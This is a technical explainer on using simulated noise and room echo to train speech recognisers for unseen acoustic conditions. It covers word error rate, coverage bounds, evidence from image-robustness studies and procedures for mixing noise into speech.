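# Simulated Corruption of Training Data as a Substitute for Data from Unseen Conditions in Speech Recognition

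## Speech recognisers, unseen conditions and simulated corruption

A speech recogniser turns recorded speech into text. It learns from examples, and the easiest examples to collect are recordings of people speaking close to a microphone in a quiet room. A recogniser trained only on these often fails in noise, in echoing rooms or with unfamiliar kinds of voice. Developers who cannot record in the conditions where the system will be used can turn to simulated corruption. They use a computer to alter copies of their clean recordings in ways meant to resemble those conditions, then train the recogniser on the altered copies.

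Suppose a team has trained a recogniser on headset speech and now wants it to transcribe meetings from a microphone on a table, several metres from some of the talkers. The team does not yet know which rooms its customers will use, so it has no recordings from them. *Far-Field Automatic Speech Recognition* (Haeb-Umbach, Heymann and colleagues, 2020) explains why the recogniser is likely to struggle. Speech loses power on its way to a distant microphone. Walls and objects reflect it, so each sound arrives many times and overlaps the next. The microphone also picks up other noise, such as ventilation or a television. Speech recorded at such a distance is called far-field speech, and public recordings of it can be hard to find. Thai, for example, had no public corpus of far-field conversation until *LOTUSDIS* (2025).

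### Learning from pairs and counting errors

Each training example for a speech recogniser pairs a recording x with its transcript y. *Automatic Speech Recognition in the Modern Era* (Tabrej, Deb and colleagues, 2025) describes a loss function that measures how far the system's output is from the transcript. Training adjusts the system's internal weights to make this loss small, but it does not account for rooms missing from the recordings. If every training recording has silent gaps between words, the system may learn to treat any sound as speech, and no training example will correct it. *A Study on Data Augmentation of Reverberant Speech for Robust Speech Recognition* (Ko, Peddinti and colleagues) states that a neural network cannot extrapolate to recordings that differ enough from its training examples.

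The usual measure of failure is the word error rate (WER). To compute it, align the system's output with the words actually spoken, count the substituted words S, the deleted words D and the inserted words I, and divide by the number N of words spoken:

$$\text{WER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}$$

If a talker says "move the budget to Friday" and the recogniser outputs "so move a budget Friday", the output has one insertion ("so"), one substitution ("a" for "the") and one deletion ("to"). That is three errors against five spoken words, so the WER is 3/5, or 60%. WER can exceed 100% because insertions have no upper limit. Saini, Bezzam and colleagues (2026), in *FFASR*, measured a WER of 137% for the smallest version of OpenAI's Whisper recogniser in loud noise, where it produced repeated phrases and invented sentences during stretches with little or no speech.

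The same benchmark indicates how difficult the meeting-room team's problem is. Saini and colleagues had 15 people read sentences in an echo-free chamber, then computed how the recordings would sound at a distance. The 15 leading systems averaged 4.4% WER on the original speech. The average rose to 29.0% when the speech passed through acoustic responses measured in a real office, and to 41.3% in simulated furnished rooms with a signal-to-noise ratio (SNR, speech power relative to noise power) of 6 decibels or less. The systems all scored between 3.8% and 5.4% on the clean speech but ranged from 28.4% to 57.0% in the loudest noise, so a clean test hardly helps a buyer choose among them. All but one of the authors work for the company that makes the room simulator, which is a reason to give the measured office more weight than the simulated rooms. Saini and colleagues note that large recognisers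 now routinely get some simulated echo in training, so these figures probably understate the error rates of a system trained only on clean speech.

The team's problem is a case of distribution shift, in which the pairs of speech and transcript a system encounters in use come from a different probability distribution than the pairs it was trained on. The US intelligence research agency IARPA created a contest on this problem, the ASpIRE challenge, which ODNI (2014) announced. Entrants had to train their systems on telephone conversations and then transcribe speech recorded by distant microphones in noisy, echoing rooms.

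Shift in speech has an acoustic part and a verbal part. People in meetings use different words from people reading audiobooks, and they put them together differently. Likhomanenko, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking Evaluation in ASR*, trained a model on 960 hours of audiobooks. It scored 2.7% WER on clean audiobook speech and 27.6% on one standard set of telephone conversations. Both kinds of speech are spoken close to the microphone, so distance doesn't explain the gap, but telephone recordings also lack the upper frequencies, so not all of it is verbal. Simulated corruption changes only the acoustic part. As Haeb-Umbach and colleagues point out, it widens the range of acoustic conditions in the training data but adds no new spoken content. If the team's clean recordings contain no speech like that in meetings, adding noise and echo will not supply it.

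### The generator and its parameters

A little notation makes the later choices easier to state. Call the procedure that turns a clean recording into a corrupted one the generator, G. For each recording it draws a set of corruption parameters, θ: a noise level, a room size, a factor by which to stretch the voice. The builders choose the distribution q from which θ comes. The corrupted recording is G(x, θ), and it keeps the transcript y of the clean one. Training then looks for the weights w that minimise the average loss over pairs and over draws of θ:

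$$\min_w \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \; \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim q} \; \ell\big(f_w(G(x,\theta)),\, y\big)$$

Here f with weights w is the recogniser, ℓ is the loss and 𝔼 denotes an average.

The target condition consists of the speakers and acoustic situation that the system will meet in use, and it has its own distribution, t. It is convenient to treat t as another distribution over θ, as though every real recording were a clean one with some noise level and some room applied to it. The problem is then that training averages over q, while the users' experience averages over t. However, a real room may alter speech in a way that G has no parameter for, and then no choice of q will reproduce it. The next section discusses whether q needs to match t or only to include it somewhere in its range.

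The objective above assumes that y is still the right transcript after the corruption. One transcription can then serve for any number of corrupted copies, which keeps the cost of transcription low. For older recognisers, the clean original also improves the labels. Those systems need a label for the speech sound at each instant, and noise and echo blur the boundaries between sounds. With simulated data, the builders can locate the sounds in the clean recording and use the same labels for the corrupted copy. According to Haeb-Umbach and colleagues, labels from clean speech can improve recognition by up to 10%.

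The assumption fails when the corruption makes speech unintelligible. If noise hides a sentence so completely that no listener could recover it, training on the pair rewards the system for guessing words without evidence in the audio. A milder version is probably more common. For example, a door slam may cover the word "not", leaving a recording that fits two opposite transcripts equally well. Added noise can also contain intelligible speech, which makes it unclear whose words the transcript should contain. An obvious precaution is to listen to the most severe examples that q can produce and check that the words are still there.

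### From mouth to microphone

Most generators for noise and echo rest on one model of how a distant recording comes about. Its main ingredient is the room impulse response (RIR): what the microphone would record if an ideal click sounded at the talker's position. The direct click arrives first, followed by its reflections, each later and usually weaker. Speech at the same position undergoes the same treatment. A digital recording is a long row of numbers, and each of those numbers acts as a small click that sets off its own scaled copy of the RIR. Add up all the copies, each starting at its own moment, and the sum is the speech as the microphone receives it. That operation is convolution, with the symbol \*:

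$$(h * x)[k] = \sum_m h[m]\, x[k-m]$$

where k counts positions in the recording. Take a toy room whose RIR is h = (1, 0, 0.5), meaning the direct sound at full strength and one echo two steps later at half strength. A sound x = (1, 2, 0) comes out as (1, 2, 0.5, 1, 0): the original, and then its echo. Real responses are far longer. In the simulator that Kim, Variani and colleagues (2017), in *Efficient Implementation of the Room Simulator*, describe, the average RIR ran to 3,893 numbers, about a quarter of a second of sound.

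Ko and colleagues write the full model with three kinds of term. In the notation used here it reads

$$\tilde{x}[k] = (h_0 * x)[k] + \sum_i (h_i * n_i)[k] + d[k]$$

The corrupted recording on the left is the sum of speech, localised noises and diffuse noise. The talker's speech x is convolved with the RIR from the talker's position, and each localised noise n, such as a printer or a slammed door, is convolved with the RIR from its own position. The noises get separate RIRs because sound from a printer in the corner reflects around the room differently than speech from a person at the table. Diffuse noise d reaches the microphone from all directions and is added without an RIR. Haeb-Umbach and colleagues and Saini and colleagues use variants of the same equation, so understanding this one is enough to follow most of the literature.

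The equation treats each RIR as fixed, which is only approximately true because people move and even a change in temperature alters the response. Haeb-Umbach and colleagues defend the simplification by pointing out that an utterance lasts only a few seconds.

A generator implements the equation as a series of random draws. Ko and colleagues' published generator picks a room, then an RIR from that room, and convolves the speech with it. With some probability, it then adds localised noises. For each noise, it chooses a recording, a position in the same room, a starting time and an SNR of 0, 5, 10, 15 or 20 decibels. Finally, it adds diffuse noise, again with some probability. Together, these choices make up θ, and q is the probability distribution they are drawn from.

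### From multi-style training to virtual rooms

Training on deliberately varied speech is older than the simulators. In 1987 Richard Lippmann, Edward Martin and Douglas Paul of Lincoln Laboratory proposed multi-style training for recognisers that had to work under stress or in loud noise but could not be trained in those conditions. Talkers produced the variety themselves by speaking the training words normally, fast, clearly, loudly and with the pitch of a question. Multi-style training cut the average error rate from 20.7% to 9.8% across normal speech and six conditions absent from training, including angry speech and speech under a heavy workload.

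Neural networks can learn from very large training sets, which made it worthwhile to simulate varied conditions instead of recording them. In 2017 Ko and colleagues took 300 hours of telephone conversation, processed copies to simulate rooms with localised noises, and cut WER on the ASpIRE challenge's development recordings from 56.3% to 34.9%. At Google, Kim and colleagues simulated a new random room each time one of their 22 million utterances was used in training. They re-recorded test sentences in a real room resembling a living room, and on the first of three devices WER fell from 52.56% to 21.69%. The two results are not directly comparable, because Google's test took ordinary voice-search recordings and changed only the acoustics, the part of the shift that simulation addresses, whereas the ASpIRE recordings were real conversation at a distance.

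Simulated corruption seems to help less when the real training data are already varied. Likhomanenko and colleagues took a model trained on five public English collections and trained it further with added noise and echo. WER on CHiME-6, a set of far-field conversations recorded in homes, fell from 56.9% to 51.7%, with no CHiME-6 recordings in the training data. The five collections may already have supplied some of the variation that simulation would otherwise add, though one comparison can't establish that.

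### How much the builders know about the target

"No target data" can describe quite different situations, and it helps to separate four levels of knowledge.

- The builders know nothing about the target.
- They know general facts, such as the typical size of a meeting room or the usual distance from a table microphone to a talker.
- They have untranscribed audio from the target.
- They have transcribed audio from the target.

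Strictly speaking, a team is working without target data only if it knows nothing about the target conditions or knows only general facts about them. Such a team has to set q from outside knowledge or make it broad. Ko and colleagues gave every room impulse response within a set the same probability. They explained in a footnote that responses resembling the test rooms deserved more weight, but that they had no estimate of what those rooms were like.

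Recordings from the target conditions, even without transcripts, allow much more. Builders can listen to them, cut background noise out of the pauses, or run a recogniser over them and train on its output. The ASpIRE challenge shows that supposedly unseen conditions can be partly known. Its rules excluded matched training data, and Hsiao, Ma and colleagues (2015), in *Robust speech recognition in unknown reverberant and noisy conditions*, called building a corpus that matches unseen conditions "a nearly unattainable goal". They hoped that enough variability would do instead. Their first generator drew room dimensions of 2 to 22 metres. They listened to its output, compared it with the challenge's development recordings, which echoed less, and narrowed the range to 2 to 5 metres. They also added 140 noise samples cut from those recordings. The rules allowed all of this, but it gave them information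 about the target that the meeting-room team doesn't have.

Target data can also influence a system through scoring. A team that tries several generators and keeps the one with the lowest WER on target recordings has used transcribed target audio, even if it trained on none of it. Ko and colleagues compared ten training recipes on the ASpIRE development set. Choosing the best of ten could hardly explain a 21-point drop in WER, but half-point differences between recipes are less reliable.

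Domain adaptation methods use target data openly, by continuing to train an existing recogniser on recordings from the place of use. This can work without human transcripts. Hsiao and colleagues adapted a network using another recogniser's output on the test audio, and WER on one of their test sets fell from 33.5% to 30.2%. With transcripts, a small amount of audio is enough for a large improvement. Likhomanenko and colleagues tested their models on noisy social-media videos, where training with simulated noise and echo had lowered WER only from 22.4% to 21.5%. Further training on one hour of transcribed video lowered it to 18.8%, slightly better than a model trained from the start on 5,000 hours of such video. A team that can get an hour of transcribed meetings therefore has good reason to do so. Simulation still helped somewhat when target audio was scarce. After adaptation on ten minutes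 of video, the model trained with simulated noise and echo had a WER of 20.8%, compared with 21.6% for the model trained without them. With ten hours of video, this advantage disappeared.

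## How close simulated corruption must come to the real condition

The meeting-room team doesn't know its customers' rooms, so its generator will almost certainly draw noise levels and room sizes in the wrong proportions. This may matter less than it seems. A generator has coverage if it sometimes produces examples like those in the target condition, whatever else it produces. It has match if it produces each kind of example as often as the target condition does. Match is the stronger property, and a team without target data can reach it only by luck. The team therefore needs to know how much coverage helps without match.

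### Three ways to miss the target

Training on simulated recordings can fail for three separate reasons, which call for different repairs.

One problem is a parameter range that is too narrow. The generator could simulate the target condition, but the θ required is outside the range of q. For example, q may cover SNRs from 0 to 30 decibels, while a customer holds meetings next to a building site at -3 decibels. Widening q solves this problem.

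The generator G may also be unable to reproduce the target condition at any setting of θ. For example, the software in the table microphone may mute quiet sounds, and G may have no setting for that. The builders then have to add muting to G or hope that a recogniser trained on other distortions will cope with it.

The last is the verbal part of distribution shift, a change in how people talk. People in meetings interrupt each other and trail off, and altering the sound of headset recordings can't add these speech patterns.

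A high WER in use doesn't show which of the three problems caused it, and a real deployment may well have all three. The guarantee below covers only the parameter range. It assumes that the generator is correct and that people speak as they do in the training data.

### What coverage guarantees

Write L(θ) for the recogniser's average loss when every recording has corruption parameters θ. The expected training loss is the average of L(θ) over q, and the expected target loss is its average over t. Suppose that t(θ)/q(θ) is never larger than some number M, so that no condition is more than M times as common in use as in training. Multiplying and dividing by q gives

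$$L_t = \int t(\theta)\,L(\theta)\,d\theta = \int \frac{t(\theta)}{q(\theta)}\,q(\theta)\,L(\theta)\,d\theta \;\le\; M\int q(\theta)\,L(\theta)\,d\theta = M\,L_q$$

The expected target loss is at most M times the expected training loss. This bound holds for any nonnegative loss, including the share of sentences with at least one mistake.

If a generator draws the SNR uniformly between 0 and 30 decibels and the target SNR is uniform between 5 and 10, the training density is 1/30 per decibel and the target density is 1/5, so M is 6. A recogniser that errs on 5% of simulated sentences then errs on at most 30% of target sentences. Reaching that limit would require every mistake to fall between 5 and 10 decibels, which is implausible because a recogniser that fails at 7 decibels will generally fail at 2 as well. If mistakes never become more common as the noise gets weaker, the worst case is a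 constant error rate from 0 to 10 decibels and no mistakes above that, which lowers the limit to 15%.

If the target instead lies between -5 and 0 decibels, the generator never draws such values, so the ratio is infinite and the guarantee disappears. A recogniser trained down to 0 decibels will probably still do nearly as well at -1, but the bound does not account for how performance carries over between neighbouring conditions. If only a small share ε of the target lies outside the training range and the loss is between 0 and 1, the target loss is at most ε plus M times the training loss.

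Widening the training range to between -10 and 40 decibels would cover both targets, but M would rise from 6 to 10. When several parameters are uncertain at once, their ratios multiply. Suppose a generator draws the length, width and height of a room independently and uniformly between 2 and 22 metres, the range Hsiao and colleagues started with, while the real rooms measure between 2 and 5 metres each way. The ratio is 20/3 for each dimension and about 296 for all three together, and a guarantee that multiplies the loss by 296 is of very little use.

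A different bound uses the total variation distance, which measures how much probability one would have to move to turn q into t. For a loss between 0 and 1,

$$L_t \le L_q + \mathrm{TV}(t,q), \qquad \mathrm{TV}(t,q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\int |t(\theta)-q(\theta)|\,d\theta$$

In the first example, t exceeds q only between 5 and 10 decibels, by 1/5 − 1/30 = 1/6 per decibel, so the total variation distance is 5/6. If 5% of training sentences contain mistakes, the upper bound for the target is 88%, which rules out very little. For the target below 0 decibels, the distance is 1 and the bound rules out nothing. Total variation measures how closely two distributions match, so it is large for a broad generator even when the generator covers the whole target. It is useful when the two distributions nearly coincide but q misses a small part of the target.

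Yoo and Yoon (2025), in *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness*, prove a bound for training on altered copies of data. The bound includes a total-variation term between the target and the original, unaltered data, which no choice of alterations can reduce. The alterations help by shrinking another term, which gets smaller as the copies fill a wider neighbourhood around each original. Clean headset speech and echoing speech hardly overlap as collections of recordings, so for the meeting-room team the total-variation term would be close to its maximum of 1.

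Neither the coverage bound nor the simple total-variation bound accounts for how the recogniser reaches its training loss. A network of limited size may do worse on every condition when it has to learn more of them, so a broader q can raise the training loss. Both bounds also use the expected loss over unlimited fresh draws, but a real team has a finite number of recordings, which a large network can memorise. If the generator is wrong, one can restate the bounds over whole recordings instead of parameters, but some real recordings then have no counterpart in training and the ratio is infinite again. Any success in that situation depends on how closely the generator's output resembles what the microphone picks up. The most systematic measurements of such similarity come from image recognition.

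### Measuring similarity in images

Image researchers usually call an alteration made in training an augmentation and one made in testing a corruption. An augmentation scheme corresponds to a generator with its q, and a test corruption corresponds to the target. In *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) studied how well the similarity between augmentations and corruptions predicts test errors.

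They began by giving every alteration a position in space. They trained a network to classify small pictures from CIFAR-10, a standard collection with ten classes, and used the activity of its last hidden layer as a description z(x) of a picture x. The position of an alteration a is the average change that it makes to this description:

$$v(a) = \mathbb{E}_x\big[z(a(x)) - z(x)\big]$$

Two alterations are similar if their positions are close, even when they change individual pixels in quite different ways. The minimal sample distance between an augmentation scheme and a corruption is then

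$$d_{\text{MSD}} = \min_{a \in A} \big\lVert v(a) - \mathbb{E}_{c}[v(c)] \big\rVert$$

Here A is a finite sample of alterations drawn from the scheme, and the average is over random versions c of the corruption. The distance is small if even one sampled alteration comes close to the typical corruption, so it measures coverage. Mintun and colleagues also computed the distance between the average alteration and the average corruption, a rough measure of how well the scheme matches the corruption.

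In a small experiment, test error followed the minimal sample distance more closely than the distance between averages. The training pictures received either impulse noise, which replaces scattered pixels with extreme values, or motion blur, and the test pictures all had impulse noise. As the share of impulse noise in training fell, the distance between averages grew steadily, but the test error and the minimal sample distance stayed low until the share was almost zero. The coverage bound allows much worse results. If 1% of the training draws follow the target distribution, the bound allows a target loss 100 times the training loss. Networks evidently do much better with rare examples than this worst case, and Mintun and colleagues suggest that networks can memorise such examples.

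The main experiment used nine basic alterations, five geometric and four of colour. Each of their 512 subsets made one scheme, which applied the alterations in sequence or overlaid the results. The researchers trained a network with each scheme and tested it on 15 corruptions at five severities. They estimated each distance from 100,000 sampled alterations. The rank correlation between distance and error exceeded 0.6 for 12 of the 15 corruptions, and reached 0.90 for impulse noise and 0.86 for motion blur. The exceptions were brightness (0.27), JPEG compression (0.33) and coarse pixels (0.35). The researchers suggest that the network's description may capture brightness badly because brightness is a single statistic that already differs a lot between pictures.

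Some of this correlation could reflect variety in general, since a scheme with more types of edit tends to come closer to every corruption. Variety can't explain all of it, because adding sideways shifts, which look like a blur when overlaid, brought a scheme much closer to motion blur but hardly any closer to impulse noise. Adding an edit that inserts bright pixels produced the opposite pattern.

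Mintun and colleagues also tested how much it helps to draw useful alterations more often, using AugMix, which blends chains of ordinary image edits. Training on about 1,000 AugMix alterations, chosen at random and then fixed, worked as well as training on the usual unlimited supply. Using only the alterations closest to the test corruptions improved results by about another percentage point, while using only the most distant ones worsened them by about 5 points. Including suitable examples therefore mattered more than how often they were drawn.

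If augmentation works because the training corruptions resemble the test corruptions, it should help less on corruptions that resemble nothing in training. To test this, the same researchers built 30 new corruptions for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and kept the ten least similar to the standard test corruptions. They adjusted the severities so that a network with ordinary training performed about equally well on the new and old sets, and they fixed the selection method before looking at how any augmentation performed.

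| Training method | Error on standard corruptions (%) | Error on dissimilar corruptions (%) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Ordinary training | 58.1 | 57.7 |
| AutoAugment (learned combinations of edits) | 55.0 | 55.7 |
| AugMix | 49.2 | 52.4 |
| Patch Gaussian (noise in square patches) | 49.3 | 56.6 |
| DeepAugment (distortion by another network) | 46.6 | 51.0 |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 41.0 | 48.3 |

Every augmentation method did worse on the new set, with losses of 0.7 to 7.3 points. Patch Gaussian lost nearly all of its advantage over ordinary training. DeepAugment combined with AugMix lost as many points but remained more than 9 points ahead, so broad schemes seem to give some protection against conditions their designers had not thought of. Five models that didn't rely mainly on augmentation showed no consistent loss, which suggests that the new corruptions were not simply harder.

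The result also matters for testing. Researchers commonly remove the exact test corruption from training and then call the test unseen, but a similar corruption left in training can produce much of the same gain. *Robust Logical Anomaly Detection under Capture Shifts via Synthetic Anomalies* (2026) describes a partial precaution. It compares two versions of an image classifier, one trained without the zoom and lighting changes that overlap with the test, and bases its conclusions about robustness on that version. Its training still includes blur and noise, which the paper acknowledges may contribute.

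### Training on one noise and testing on another

In the earlier *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) trained networks from scratch on photographs in 16 classes, so guessing gives about 6% accuracy. Networks trained on a single kind of distortion far outperformed human observers on it, but gained little on other distortions and sometimes got worse. To people, salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, looks fairly similar to uniform noise, which adds a random amount to each pixel, but a network trained on the first performed at chance on the second.

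Training on a variety of distortions didn't prepare the networks for unseen noise. Geirhos and colleagues trained two more networks, one on every distortion except uniform noise and the other on every distortion except salt-and-pepper noise. Both performed well on all eight of their training conditions but scored only 11% to 14% on the noise they had not seen. A network trained on that exact noise scored above 70%.

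Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020), in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, disputed how general this was, pointing out that the earlier noise had been far more severe. They took a network trained on clean ImageNet photographs and trained it further with Gaussian noise added to half the images in each batch. With a well-chosen noise level, accuracy on blur, weather and digital corruptions rose from 42.3% to 47.1%, although this training included none of them. Accuracy on clean images fell only from 76.1% to 75.9%. Training with a mixture of five weaker noise levels raised accuracy on the same corruptions to only 45.2%.

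The experiments differ in more than the severity of the corruption, because the network in the later one was already well trained on clean images and continued to train on them. Together they suggest that moderate corruption can help modestly in conditions it doesn't resemble, but that a larger benefit can't be relied on.

Both used networks that are small by present standards. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) tested 58 vision models, many of them trained on huge collections of web images, with six deliberately bizarre distortions such as mosaics of other pictures. The best models now matched or beat the best of 19 human observers, a reversal of the 2018 finding. Further training on the same six distortions still helped a great deal, raising one large model's accuracy from 45.2% to 80.6% on mosaics and from 24.6% to 67.4% on pictures covered with stickers. Li and colleagues also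 found that web images already contain blur, noise and compression like those in the older tests, so a model may score well on those tests because its training data happened to include similar distortions. The same may be true of a speech recogniser trained on a vast quantity of web audio.

Some evidence also supports matching the real condition, at least in severity. *Neural networks become centroid classifiers when trained on heavily corrupted inputs* (2026) reports accuracy for many combinations of training and test corruption levels. For each test level, the best training level was about equal to it, and training on clean data was not best for corrupted tests. These results can help a team choose a single training level, but they don't show how much accuracy it would lose by training on a range that includes the right one.

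### Synthetic corruptions and natural shifts

In all these experiments the test corruptions came from a computer too. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, asked whether robustness to synthetic corruption carries over to unmodified photographs from new sources. They evaluated 204 ImageNet models in 213 test conditions. Better models tend to do better everywhere, so they separated robustness from general accuracy by defining effective robustness:

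$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_2(f) - \beta\big(\mathrm{acc}_1(f)\big)$$

Here acc₁ is a model's accuracy on the standard test, acc₂ is its accuracy on the shifted test, and β is the shifted-test accuracy expected of an ordinary model with the same standard accuracy. A model with positive ρ loses less accuracy on the shifted test than expected from its standard accuracy.

One comparison used ImageNetV2, a new test set collected by repeating the original ImageNet procedure. Effective robustness to synthetic corruptions had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness on ImageNetV2. For tiny adversarial changes, designed to fool the network, the correlation was -0.05. Training on larger and more varied data was the main approach that helped, but its benefit was small and inconsistent. The best such model reduced the loss of accuracy on ImageNetV2 from 8.6 points to 7.5.

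How serious an objection this is to simulation depends on what changed. ImageNetV2 differs from the original in which photographs the collectors selected, and no blur or noise setting reproduces that difference. In the terms used above, it is closer to changed speech than to a wrong parameter range. Taori and colleagues also stress that their averages don't rule out a particular synthetic corruption predicting a particular natural one.

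Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, looked for sets of synthetic corruptions that better predict robustness to natural shifts. They started with 40 corruptions and measured, for each pair, how much training on either one helped with the other. Grouping corruptions with similar patterns gave six categories, five of which have a recognisable theme: spatial changes, blurs, lighting, fine-grained artefacts and colour. They then built thousands of test sets from these categories and correlated the accuracy losses of 21 models on each with their losses on five natural test sets.

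Test sets of six corruptions had an average correlation of 0.668 when the corruptions came from two categories, 0.694 when they came from three and 0.716 when they came from all six. A set of 18 corruptions spread evenly over the six categories reached 0.748, compared with 0.702 and 0.650 for two established sets. Among sets of 12, the correlation fell from 0.740 for a balanced set to 0.680 for the most uneven one. ImageNetV2 was an exception, and the established sets predicted it better (0.857 and 0.920, against 0.785).

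Those figures are far higher than 0.24, and much of the difference is probably due to the measure. Laugros and colleagues correlated raw losses of accuracy, which tend to be smaller for better models on any test, whereas effective robustness removes the part explained by a model's general quality. The comparison between selections is more informative than the absolute values. It suggests covering different kinds of corruption instead of adding more versions of one kind, though the corruptions were used for testing, not training.

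An artificial corruption does not always predict performance in the real condition it is named after. In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) tested models that label every pixel of a street scene, comparing their scores on artificial corruptions with their scores on photographs taken in real bad weather and darkness. Averaged over 15 artificial corruptions, the correlation was 0.759. For snow alone it was 0.867, even though the artificial snow did not look like real snow. Artificial fog predicted performance in real fog less well (0.349) than artificial frost did (0.680), and changed brightness was a weak predictor of performance at night (0.270). A team that adds a parameter called "fog" or "room" therefore still has to test whether it predicts performance in real fog or real rooms.

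### Altering what actually varies

The pessimistic results mostly concern general-purpose corruptions. In *Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations*, Gao, Sagawa and colleagues (2023) instead based their augmentations on what differs between the places where a system will be used. They call each place, such as a hospital, a wildlife camera or a microphone, a domain. Some of the features that vary between domains are a nuisance, while others are useful. In bird recordings, for example, the microphone's gain is a nuisance, but background insect noise helps indicate the habitat and therefore which birds are likely. A targeted augmentation randomises the nuisance features and keeps the useful ones.

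Gao and colleagues analysed a linear model with unlimited data from each of D training domains. Let p be the number of features that vary between domains, and C a constant that depends on how much the useful ones matter. The expected excess error in new domains, relative to the best possible model, is then

$$\text{no augmentation: } \ge C\Big(1-\frac{D}{p}\Big) \ \ (D<p), \qquad \text{randomising everything: } = C$$

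With 505 such features and 50 domains, a model trained without augmentation keeps at least 90% of C, no matter how much data each domain has, because it can still use the nuisance features of those 50 domains as if they were predictive. Generic augmentation has the same lower bound because it alters features that don't vary between domains. With targeted augmentation, the excess error shrinks roughly as (log D)/D once the number of domains, D, is large enough for learning the useful features alone.

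The experiments agreed with the theory. In tissue slides, where stain colour is a nuisance that varies between hospitals, randomising the colour raised accuracy on an unseen hospital to 90.5%, against 75.3% for the best alternative. The test closest to speech used bird recordings from nine microphones. The researchers cut out the calls, pasted them onto other recordings from the same region and varied the apparent gain. On unfamiliar microphones, this gave a macro F1 (a score out of 100 that counts every species equally) of 37.8, compared with 27.8 without augmentation and 31.8 for the best alternative. When they pasted calls onto backgrounds from any region, which removed the clue to habitat, the score fell to 33.7. The two versions scored about the same on familiar microphones, at 75.6 and 76.0, so the harm from mixing regions showed only on unfamiliar ones.

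The gains were smaller, 1.1 points on the tissue slides and 2.0 on wildlife photographs, when the starting model had already been trained on a huge collection of images. *Improving Out-of-Domain Robustness with Targeted Augmentation in Frequency and Pixel Spaces* (2025) uses the same division into useful and nuisance features and extends the approach to the frequency content of images.

### From pictures to speech

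The coverage bound applies to sound as well as pictures, because its derivation doesn't depend on the type of data. The experimental numbers may not carry over to speech recognition, because most of the networks in these studies chose a single label for a whole picture, and those trained on bird calls chose one for a whole clip. A speech recogniser produces a sequence of words and can use the neighbouring words to guess one that noise has hidden. Echo also spreads each sound over the sounds that follow it, so one word can overlap the next. The nearest equivalent in the image studies is motion blur, which is also a convolution, but a photograph doesn't contain a sequence of words that it could blur together.

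The findings most likely to transfer seem to be those with a plausible mechanism in both fields. A large network can learn from rare examples, so even a small share of recordings like the target should help considerably. If 1% of a 1,000-hour simulated training set resembles the customers' rooms, that is still ten hours. Likhomanenko and colleagues needed only one hour of transcribed video to adapt a recogniser, which is consistent with this, although they used that hour for further training and didn't mix it in from the start. The room where people speak is also a poor clue to their exact words, so randomising it should reduce accuracy less than randomising a bird's habitat.

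The near-chance scores on unseen noise probably underestimate how well simulated corruption can work for speech. Kim and colleagues trained only with simulated rooms and more than halved WER on sentences re-recorded in a real one, so their generator must have resembled real conditions closely enough in the respects that mattered. The warning about natural shifts is harder to dismiss. When Likhomanenko and colleagues added noise and echo, WER on conversations recorded in homes fell only to 51.7%, and differences in the speech itself may account for part of the remaining error.

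A speech team also can't simply rely on the minimal sample distance. Computing it requires examples of the target corruption, which a team without target data lacks. Similarity between training and test noise has also failed to predict WER in at least one speech experiment, described in the section on checking a simulator. Whether room parameters matched to the target work better than random ones also has to be tested on speech, as the section on the accuracy of room simulation discusses.

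## Adding background noise

Background noise is the easiest part of a target condition to simulate, because sounds from different sources add together at the microphone. A generator needs a stock of noise recordings and a rule for how loud to make them. If coverage matters more than matching the target condition, the stock should include noise similar to the target's, even if the generator rarely uses it. The difficulty is knowing which noises affect a recogniser in similar ways.

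### Mixing noise into speech

For each clean recording x, the generator goes through six steps:

1. Pick a noise recording at random.
2. Pick a random starting point in it and cut out a segment n as long as the speech, repeating the noise if it is too short.
3. Draw an SNR from q.
4. Compute the factor g that brings the noise to that SNR.
5. Add the scaled noise to the speech, giving x + gn.
6. Check that the sum fits within the range of the audio format, and turn it down if it doesn't.

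*Experimental Framework for the Performance Evaluation of Speech Recognition Front-ends* (Hirsch, 2001) describes essentially this procedure for building standard noisy training and test sets. The random starting point lets one long recording supply many different segments. Few teams need to write the code themselves, since toolkits such as SpeechBrain include a function that randomly selects the noise and the SNR and mixes the noise into the speech.

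The scale factor follows from the definition of SNR. Let P be the power of a signal, the average of its squared samples. Multiplying the noise by g multiplies its power by g², so

$$\text{SNR} = 10\log_{10}\frac{P_x}{g^2 P_n} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad g = \sqrt{\frac{P_x}{P_n\,10^{\text{SNR}/10}}}$$

Suppose the speech has power 0.01, the noise has power 0.04 and the generator has drawn an SNR of 5 decibels. This SNR is a power ratio of 10 to the power 0.5, or about 3.16, so the noise gain g is the square root of 0.01/(0.04 × 3.16), or about 0.28. The scaled noise has a power of about 0.0032, a little under a third of the speech power.

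The noise level depends on which part of the recording counts as speech. If words fill only a quarter of a recording and the rest is silence, averaging over the whole file makes the speech power four times too small, an error of 6 decibels. A generator set to an SNR of 5 decibels then makes the noise 11 decibels weaker than the words. Recordings with long pauses would get milder noise than tightly trimmed ones, and the real distribution of SNRs would differ from the builders' chosen q. Measuring speech power only while someone is speaking avoids this error. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) recommendation *Objective measurement of active speech level* (2026) describes a standard way to do this, and Hirsch used an earlier version.

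Average power can be misleading for noise as well. If a door slam lasts a tenth of a second in a ten-second segment that is otherwise silent, its power during the slam is 100 times the segment's average. At a nominal SNR of 5 decibels, the SNR during the slam is -15 decibels. Deep rumble can dominate the noise power while masking few speech sounds. Hirsch passed both the speech and the noise through a telephone filter, flat from 300 to 3,400 hertz, before comparing their power, which reduces the influence of rumble on the scale factor.

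The last step prevents clipping, an unintended distortion that occurs when peaks too large for the file format are cut off. Hirsch changed the speech level only if the sum of speech and noise overflowed, which in earlier work had happened only at an SNR of -5 decibels. Turning down the whole mixture preserves the SNR.

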